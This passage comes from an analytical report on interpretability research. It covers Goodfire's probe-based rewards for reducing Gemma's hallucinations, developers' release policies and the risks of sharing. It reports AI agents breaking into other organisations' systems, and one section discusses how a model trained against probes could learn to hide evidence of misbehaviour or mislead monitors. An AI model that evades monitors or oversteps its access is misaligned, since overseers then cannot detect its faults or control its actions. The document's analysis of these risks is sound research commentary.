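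The researchers next showed Gemma each unsupported claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim, and asked it to keep, correct or retract it. Gemma did this badly. It tried to correct 48% of the claims, but Gemini judged only 15% of those corrections successful. It retracted another 13%, and 69% of those retractions were good. The proportion of unsupported claims that Gemma handled properly was therefore about

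0.48 × 0.15 + 0.13 × 0.69 ≈ 0.16

or 16%. Gemini's verdicts on the claims and repairs became the labels for four probes, all of which read Gemma's activations. The probes are a little more complex than a linear probe, because they use a form of attention to combine information from several tokens.

Training then repeats the following steps. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma has written that the baseball player Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times.

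1. One probe marks where the claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that it is false.
2. If that probability is high enough, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate context and chooses whether to keep, correct or retract it. Here it writes that Ruth won seven titles, not 12.
3. A reward probe estimates the probability that the repair has resolved the error. There is one reward probe for corrections and another for retractions.
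4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that repairs with high scores become more likely.

The probe's estimate is only one part of the reward:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores the first two from the text, which discourages the model from writing gibberish that scores well on the probe. A repair with a probe score of 0.94 and full marks for relevance would receive only 0.19 if its legibility were 0.2. The researchers also adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Retracting a claim is easier to learn than correcting it, so the model might otherwise have retracted nearly everything.

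The Qwen team had used features to produce bad answers for reinforcement learning. Goodfire's probes instead judge answers that the model writes without steering.

### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues report that using the trained model together with the probes reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 questions kept out of training. While the model writes its answer, the probes flag suspicious claims. The model writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim, the reward probes help select one, and the model continues its answer with that repair included.

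| What runs when a user asks a question | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model with probes, repairs included in the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model with probes, repairs kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, repairs included in the answer | 58% |

Without the probes, the reduction falls from 58 percentage points to 10. The second row also shows that more than half of the 58-point reduction is possible without reinforcement learning. A company that wanted the full benefit would have to run the probes in its product and accept answers that are interrupted to correct mistakes.

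The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, comes from the effect of a repair on the rest of the answer. The model no longer builds on the original error, and seeing its own corrections may make it more cautious. The repairs themselves account for only 13 points. Of every 100 original hallucinations, training and this effect on later text remove 45. The probes detect 56% of the remaining 55, and the model properly corrects or retracts 58% of those:

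55 × 0.56 × 0.58 ≈ 18

The net reduction is 13 instead of 18, presumably because the probes also flag some true claims, and the model may then introduce errors into them. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were not hallucinations.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so its own 10% reduction did not come from saying less. With repairs included in the text, the count fell to 59.1, so a small part of the larger reduction may come from fewer claims. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, which suggests that their general quality had hardly changed.

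The team also ran ten standard benchmarks. The next table gives the results for five, with Google's published score for the original model where the paper lists one.

| Benchmark | Google's score | Goodfire's score for the same model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
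| MATH (harder mathematics) | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | – | 26.3 | 27.3 |

Most scores barely moved, but MMLU fell by 2 points. That test has about 14,000 questions, so if the team used all of them, the drop amounts to about 280 answers and is unlikely to be due to chance. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web post that accompanied the paper, therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports no degradation on standard benchmarks. The mathematics results also offer limited reassurance, because the model scored only 23.3 on MATH in Goodfire's test setup, while Google reports 83.8 for the same model. A setup that misses so much of a model's ability could also miss a loss of ability.

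### Why a cheap reward could matter more than steering

Ember mostly offered customers another way to get behaviour they could ask for in a prompt. A reward for factual accuracy addresses a harder problem. Developers have quickly improved models at tasks whose answers a program can check, and they would like to do the same for other tasks. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the same method to train models to flatter users less and write code with less padding. A developer could sell either improvement, and the part of the gain that comes from training adds nothing to the cost of running the model.

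The paper estimates that scoring the repairs with Gemini and web search for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Scoring them with the probes cost roughly $3,818, about 90 times less. The total saving is smaller because this comparison leaves out the cost of producing the labels, for which Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice each and graded more than 500,000 corrections. A developer would recover that expense only by training for long enough or reusing the probes. The exact amounts are uncertain, because Goodfire's web post gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole training run, which is less than the paper's figure for the rewards alone.

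In a separate test, an interpretability method also did better than a prompt, which is unusual. The original Gemma wrote 256 possible repairs for each hallucination, and the researchers selected among them either with the reward probes or by asking Gemma to rate each repair from 1 to 10. Repairs selected with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained useful information that its ratings did not reflect.

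Goodfire offers several possible explanations for this gap. Training may have rewarded confident writing more than accuracy. The model may fail to distinguish requests for facts from requests for fiction. It may also check facts at a stage of its computation that has little influence on its output.

The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on Gemini's labels and the prompted Gemma was not. A competent engineer with the same labels could have fine-tuned Gemma on the roughly 75,000 corrections that Gemini had judged successful, or trained a small language model to predict Gemini's labels. The paper's main results include neither alternative. They show that probes make reinforcement learning affordable here, but not that a developer needs interpretability to do it.

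The reliance on Gemini limits who would benefit, because a smaller developer can use a stronger company's model as a grader, but the company with the strongest model has no better one to learn from. However, Gemini's advantage came partly from web search, and a leading developer could give its own model the same tool or pay human experts. The team also tested only one model, so the results may not hold for much larger ones, which may already make better use of what their activations contain and leave less for a probe to add.

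The design does avoid the usual obstacle to reusing a probe on another model. Goodfire's reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the repair, so the model in training could be a different one. Prasad and colleagues point this out, although they trained only Gemma. A rival with these probes could run them on the publicly available Gemma and use the scores to train its own model. The rewards would be limited by Gemma's knowledge of the subject, which might be too little to train a stronger model.

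### Whether training makes the probes less trustworthy

Many safety researchers would object to using probes in this way. Developers want probes to reveal when a model is doing something wrong. If training rewards a model for a good probe score, the model may learn to hide the evidence without changing its behaviour. It would then score as honest, and the developer could no longer use the probe to detect misbehaviour.

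Goodfire's main safeguard is the frozen copy of Gemma. In ordinary training against a probe, the model can raise its score by changing its activations. Here the reward depends on how the frozen copy represents the text, so the trained model can raise its score only by writing something different. It could still find wording that misleads the probe. The paper shows an unsuccessful correction that scored 0.785 out of 1, so the probe does make mistakes that training could exploit.

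The researchers looked for signs of this. They had Gemini judge the final answers separately from the probes, and its ratings of the model's repairs improved over training. They also used the reward probes to choose among repairs, which worked essentially as well with the trained model's own activations as with the frozen copy's. The probes that detect false claims still caught 56% of hallucinations in the trained model's answers, but this is weaker evidence because training never used their scores as a reward.

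These results are good for a method that many people expected to fail, but they have limits. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so a model that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would look successful in the final test. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk. They compared the two sets of activations in only one training run, and they accept that longer training might teach a model to evade the probes. A probe for false statements about baseball is a fairly easy case, and failure would have worse consequences with a probe meant to detect deception.

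### Goodfire's plan for "intentional design"

Goodfire regards the hallucination experiment as an early step. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath describes a plan to control what a model learns from each training example. He calls this intentional design and compares it to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

His example is a text in which someone solves a mathematics problem while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts makes the model better at mathematics and also more likely to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire estimates how much the text would affect each SAE feature:

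effect on a feature = average over tokens of z × (d · g)

Here z is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which describes how the training loss would change with the activation. If a token has a pirate feature with z = 2 and d · g = 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's average. A mathematics feature with z = 3 and d · g = 0.4 contributes 1.2 to its own average. A developer could read the list of affected features, then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate accent.

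Rejecting a lesson is harder than finding it. McGrath warns that removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns the same thing another way. He says other algorithms can reject the lesson, but the essay doesn't explain how they work. He also concedes that a developer could solve this example by ordinary means, such as writing mathematics solutions without the pirate talk.

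McGrath expects the approach to produce models that learn from fewer examples and follow their developers' intentions more closely. Learning from fewer examples is a capability gain, and because both benefits would come from the same tools, Goodfire could hardly offer developers one without the other.

McGrath answers two worries about this plan. The first is that interpretability can't serve as an independent safety test once developers have used it in training. He proposes using different tools for training and testing, but calls all such solutions hypothetical and notes that the separation would be imperfect if both sets of tools relied on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. The second worry is that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves without limit. McGrath writes that Goodfire is not trying to do this and wants to learn from specialised scientific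 models instead, but Goodfire's aims do not restrict what customers or readers do with the methods.

### Selling the same tools to competitors

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, the second time at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The investment firm B Capital led the second round, and the software company Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part.

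Some of Goodfire's partners work outside AI development. For example, the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, works with the company on genomics. Goodfire's newer platform, Silico, plans and runs interpretability experiments for its users. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Silico's tools include probes, SAEs and methods for tracing behaviour to training data.

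Goodfire's most important relationship with an AI developer, OpenAI, came out of a series of security failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, talked to Goodfire several times as OpenAI tried to find out why its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported the talks in November. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, adds that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling their technology to several AI developers. It also says that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

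On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will study OpenAI's models during training runs, for debugging as well as alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish them. The work is a safety assessment, but finding out why a training run has gone wrong also helps a developer build a better model.

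If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have kept the company's methods to itself. An independent supplier instead makes money by selling the same improvement to as many customers as possible. Any gain therefore reaches competing developers even if no one publishes a paper, so the limits on publication that Soares proposed would not prevent this. A contract can keep one customer's data and models secret, but Goodfire's staff will still learn which methods work on the largest models and can use that knowledge for the next customer. Smaller developers may benefit most, since they could buy tools they could not afford to develop.

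It is unclear how much new capability Goodfire could spread among AI developers. The public evidence for feature rewards comes from Goodfire's own experiment on one public model, and OpenAI's announcement concerns assessment, not a plan to train its models with Goodfire's probes.

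## Which interpretability work developers release and which they keep

Goodfire sells its tools and expertise, but the large developers release a good deal of interpretability work for free. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba have all published code, trained tools or detailed findings that a competitor can use. They have also kept some of their tools private. They may have done so out of fear of competition or for other reasons, and developers rarely explain what they withhold. Their choices therefore don't reliably show which parts of the research they think could help a rival.

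### What developers have published

Before 2024, most SAE research covered either tiny models or a single layer of a larger one. In July 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs have over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Training them took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Anyone who works with these two models can download the SAEs instead of repeating this work.

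The team also published Mishax, a software tool it used for much of its interpretability work, and used a new SAE design called JumpReLU, which works on any model. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and, like the Top-k rule, leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike that rule, it lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides tools for the whole Gemma 3 family, including the 12-billion-parameter model that Goodfire used for its probes. It came out in December, nine months after Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized basic SAE research. Doubts about SAEs evidently did not stop the company from publishing tools, and a developer may even find it easier to give away a tool it no longer expects much from.

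OpenAI's strongest models are closed, so it made different choices about what to release. In June 2024, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues, described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. The Qwen team later used the paper's method for reviving dead features. Gao and colleagues released their training code and a website for viewing features, but the SAEs they released were for GPT-2, whose weights are public. In November 2025, OpenAI released code and weights for small research models in which most of the weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to isolate.

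Anthropic has similarly published research on its closed models without giving outsiders the access they would need to repeat it. In March 2025 it published a study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of those models. In May it released a library that lets outsiders trace circuits in public models such as Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but not in Claude. For the Gemma model, the library used trained components from Gemma Scope, which was released by a competitor, Google DeepMind. Anthropic's 2026 paper on constitutional classifiers describes the design of the probes that check exchanges with Claude and how much compute they use, but an outsider could not run those probes without Claude's activations. The same is true of Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on probes for Gemini, which an outsider could not run without Gemini's activations.

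All the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* are for models with public weights.

In the table, a dash means that the release consisted mainly of other material.

| Release | Model | Findings | Code | Trained artefacts | Stated reason or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B (public) | – | Mishax | More than 400 SAEs | Help researchers build safeguards, and make Gemma 2 the best family for open interpretability research |
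| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | All Gemma 3 models (public) | – | – | A suite of interpretability tools | Accelerate AI safety research |
| OpenAI's SAE paper, 2024 | GPT-4 (closed), GPT-2 (public) | How to train very large SAEs, with examples of GPT-4 features | Training code | SAEs for GPT-2 only | Make it easier to train SAEs at scale |
| OpenAI's sparse models, 2025 | Small research models (public) | Circuits for simple tasks | Yes | The models themselves | Make models easier to understand |
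| Anthropic's circuit tracing, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed), Gemma and Llama models (public) | Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A library | For the public models only | Let more researchers study how models work |
| Anthropic's classifier paper, 2026 | Claude (closed) | Design, accuracy and cost of probes | – | – | Protect against misuse at lower cost |
| Google DeepMind's probe paper, 2026 | Gemini (closed) | Design, accuracy and cost of probes | – | – | Detect misuse at lower cost |
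| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen models (public) | Uses of SAEs in developing models | For the language-switching method, with an earlier paper | 14 groups of SAEs | Support research and practical model development |

### How far the pattern holds

All the trained tools in the table are for models with public weights. For GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, the developers published findings and methods but not the tools.

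This is weaker evidence about motives than it looks, because the closed models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also their most valuable ones. The table can't show whether a developer keeps a tool private because the model is closed or because it is commercially important. Alibaba's releases provide a partial test. It published the weights of its largest Qwen3.5 model, but *Qwen-Scope* stops at 35 billion parameters and leaves that model out. Commercial importance might explain the gap, but so might the extra computing generally needed to train SAEs for a larger model.

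The table also leaves out anything developers never mention. A company that found a large improvement through interpretability and kept it secret would look the same as one that found nothing.

### Reasons for withholding a tool

Developers more readily explain why they share their interpretability work than why they withhold some of it. Their reasons for withholding sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for closed models therefore have to be inferred, and the best evidence is who would gain what from each kind of release.

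Fear of helping rivals is a poor explanation for what developers release and keep. An SAE trained on Claude would be of little use in a competitor's model, while a good method for training SAEs works on almost any model. A developer that mainly wanted to hinder its rivals would hide the method and have less reason to withhold the SAE. OpenAI published its method but withheld its GPT-4 SAE, and Alibaba later used part of the method. Rivalry could still explain which findings developers never publish, but there is no public record of those.

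A developer may also want to hide facts about the model itself. An SAE's decoder has one row for each number in an activation, so its shape reveals the model's width, and a set of SAEs for every layer reveals how many layers there are. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, of which attention accounts for roughly a third and the MLP for the rest. An outsider could therefore estimate the model's size:

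parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, so the formula gives

12 × 36 × 4,096² ≈ 7.2 billion

which is close to the true figure of about 8 billion. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers and a width of 2,048, it gives 2.4 billion. That is far below the model's 30 billion parameters but close to the 3 billion it uses for each token. Alibaba loses nothing by this, because it publishes these details anyway, but OpenAI has never confirmed the size of GPT-4. Labelled features would also show what concepts a closed model represents. And some findings about how a model's safeguards work could help people who want to get around them.

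The simplest explanation is that outsiders could not use the tool, because they have no access to the closed model's activations.

That is a good reason not to release the files, but it doesn't explain why developers don't let outsiders use their tools through a website or programming interface. Anthropic briefly offered limited access of this kind with Golden Gate Claude, and Goodfire's Ember offered much fuller access for public models. Demand may be small, since prompting usually steers models better, and running the service costs money.

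Protecting the model is a more plausible motive here. In *The Singapore Consensus*, an agenda for AI safety research, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn that people can copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate it. They don't discuss activations in this context, but activations might make imitation easier because they hold much more data than the model's text output. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, although much of that is redundant.

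Developers can also give only a few outsiders access. Song and colleagues call for secure systems in which an auditor can test a model without seeing its parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests the auditor runs. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire achieves something similar by bringing the researchers into the company. Such arrangements protect the weights, but other scientists can't check the results.

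SAE files for closed models are of no use to outsiders, which is enough to explain why developers don't release them. Developers must have another reason for not offering hosted tools, perhaps cost or a wish to protect the model. Neither explanation requires developers to believe that interpretability gives rivals new capabilities.

### What developers say about competition

Lieberum and colleagues gave safety as the main purpose of Gemma Scope, which they hoped would lead to better protection against false claims, jailbreaks and deceptive AI agents. They also said they wanted to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research, though they did not discuss competitors.

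That second aim gives a developer a selfish reason to share. Researchers tend to study models with good tools, so Google learns about Gemma's faults from people it doesn't have to pay. For example, when Alibaba's researchers used Gemma Scope to test SASFT, Google gained a published way to make Gemma switch languages less often.

The Qwen team is more open about wanting practical benefits. It hopes that *Qwen-Scope* will help developers as well as researchers, and that they will discover "additional valuable applications". It does not exclude developers who compete with Alibaba. Like Google, Alibaba stands to benefit if outsiders improve its public models.

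The release comes with other conditions. In a section on social impact, the Qwen team writes that interpretability research does not yet provide enough protection against misuse. The team prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to create or spread harmful content, including material that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses authorization, and the project owner has the final say on what the statement means.

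The rule about capabilities, read strictly, could bar a competitor from using the SAEs to alter a commercial model, which is close to what the Qwen team demonstrates. But the team's invitation to developers suggests a narrower meaning, such as a ban on sabotage. The licence that accompanies the files determines how far the statement is binding. Alibaba would find breaches hard to detect, because a company can run the SAEs on its own computers and a model trained with the penalty on language features contains no SAE when it is finished. The conditions also don't stop a rival from reading the report and training its own SAEs.

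Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed competition more directly in "The Urgency of Interpretability", an essay from April 2025. He argued that researchers need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and urged competitors, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into the field. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, particularly in industries that value explanations of a model's decisions, and that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest in interpretability too.

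This is a documented case of a developer expecting interpretability to help it compete. However, the benefit he describes is a selling point, which doesn't require a more capable model. His argument also assumes that rivals couldn't catch up just by reading Anthropic's papers. Otherwise, they could wait for Anthropic to publish instead of funding their own research. He may have meant that a company needs its own specialists to apply the research, or that Anthropic would keep some of its commercial work private. The essay was partly an attempt to persuade rivals to spend more on interpretability, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's hopes than of how large the advantage would be.

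Formal publication policies give only general guidance. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It classed interpretability separately, as alignment research. This division is hard to apply to work like Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads, which was intended as alignment research but which the designers of H3 used to build a new architecture.

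Google DeepMind's policy may be more restrictive. In April 2025, current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The policy evidently allows publication of some interpretability work on a flagship model, since the company published its paper on Gemini's probes the following year. Outsiders can't tell whether that paper was delayed or what it omits.

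### How outside analysts judge the risk of sharing

Governments face a similar question when they consider working with a rival country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine the risks of joint AI safety research, with the United States and China as their main example. They distinguish the risk that such research could advance the global frontier of capabilities from the risk that it could help one country catch up with another.

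If Google published a method that improved every developer's models equally, the best available model would improve without changing which company was ahead. If the method instead fixed a weakness that only Google's rivals still had, they would catch up, but the best available model would stay the same. A leading company might accept the first outcome and object to the second, while someone who fears faster AI progress would worry more about the first.

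Bucknall and colleagues rated four research areas for these two risks, and for the risks of exposing sensitive information and giving a partner opportunities to do harm.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
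| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they don't include interpretability. The paper's closest category is infrastructure, which covers software for safety research such as NNsight, a tool for studying the internals of public models.

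Bucknall and colleagues think general research software could help someone build more capable models, but would probably add little to existing AI software. They also think a country could not easily gain a secret lead by using shared infrastructure, because its partners would probably notice. That may be true of a computing centre that two countries run together, but a company can download Gemma Scope's files and use them without Google's knowledge.

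One of their historical examples is closer to what developers do with interpretability. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It wanted Soviet weapons to be safe, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about American weapons. OpenAI could likewise explain how to train an SAE without releasing the one it trained on GPT-4.

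Song and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would want to share even with competitors. They compare these areas to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate because accidents damage the whole industry. Their examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, warnings about dangerous capabilities, records of serious incidents, and lessons about how well companies manage risk. They say that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

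Song and colleagues discuss interpretability elsewhere in the document, in the part on developing trustworthy systems, where they place it under verification with robustness testing and formal proofs. They say it could help researchers find and change a model's representations of harmful concepts such as deception, but that the field still needs techniques that scale and that outperform methods which don't look inside the model. They do not mark it as an area of mutual interest, but this doesn't mean they rejected it, since they say they have not highlighted every example.

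In their introduction, Song and colleagues name "certain verification mechanisms" as a promising area for cooperation and cite Bucknall and colleagues, who gave verification some of their lowest risk ratings. This does not show that Song and colleagues endorsed sharing interpretability work, because the two groups use the word differently. Song and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking whether a system works as its designers specified, which includes studying its internals. Bucknall and colleagues use it to mean confirming a claim that someone has already made about a system, such as a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset. Finding out what data an unknown model was trained on would not count as verification in this second sense.

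Most interpretability research resembles the second task because it looks for unknown properties of a model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that methods that reveal such properties could advance capabilities or help a rival. By their reasoning, interpretability would probably rate closer to "minimal to moderate" than to "minimal", although they don't make this judgment themselves. A probe that confirms a known property would rate lower than an SAE used to search for faults in training.

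The two documents are also not independent assessments. Several people contributed to both, including Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and Fazl Barez, and Song and colleagues base their account of what rivals could share partly on the earlier paper. Neither group tested whether any release had helped a competitor.

### Misuse as a reason for secrecy

Barez also led the 2026 survey of interpretability for safety, which covers the misuse of published methods and lists attacks that use interpretability among the current risks. Its main example is knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact in a model by adjusting a small part of its weights. The same technique that lets a developer correct a false belief also lets an attacker insert one. Early methods often damaged a model's other abilities, which limited their use for either purpose. Newer ones cause much less damage, so harmful edits are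 also harder to notice.

Barez and colleagues respond by stressing control over who can access deployed models and the ability to audit those models for changes. They also published notebooks of working code that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. In effect, they respond to dual use by favoring securing models over closing the field. This is a sensible defense against editing, since an attacker must be able to change a model's weights to edit its knowledge. It offers less protection for public models, which anyone can download, edit and pass on.

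It also addresses a different concern from the one in the 2023 dispute over publishing. The survey sorts the risks of interpretability into false confidence, tools that fail in use, attacks, and resources diverted from other safety work, and does not list help for competing developers. Controlling access to a deployed model would not reduce that risk, because a competitor would apply the published method to its own model.
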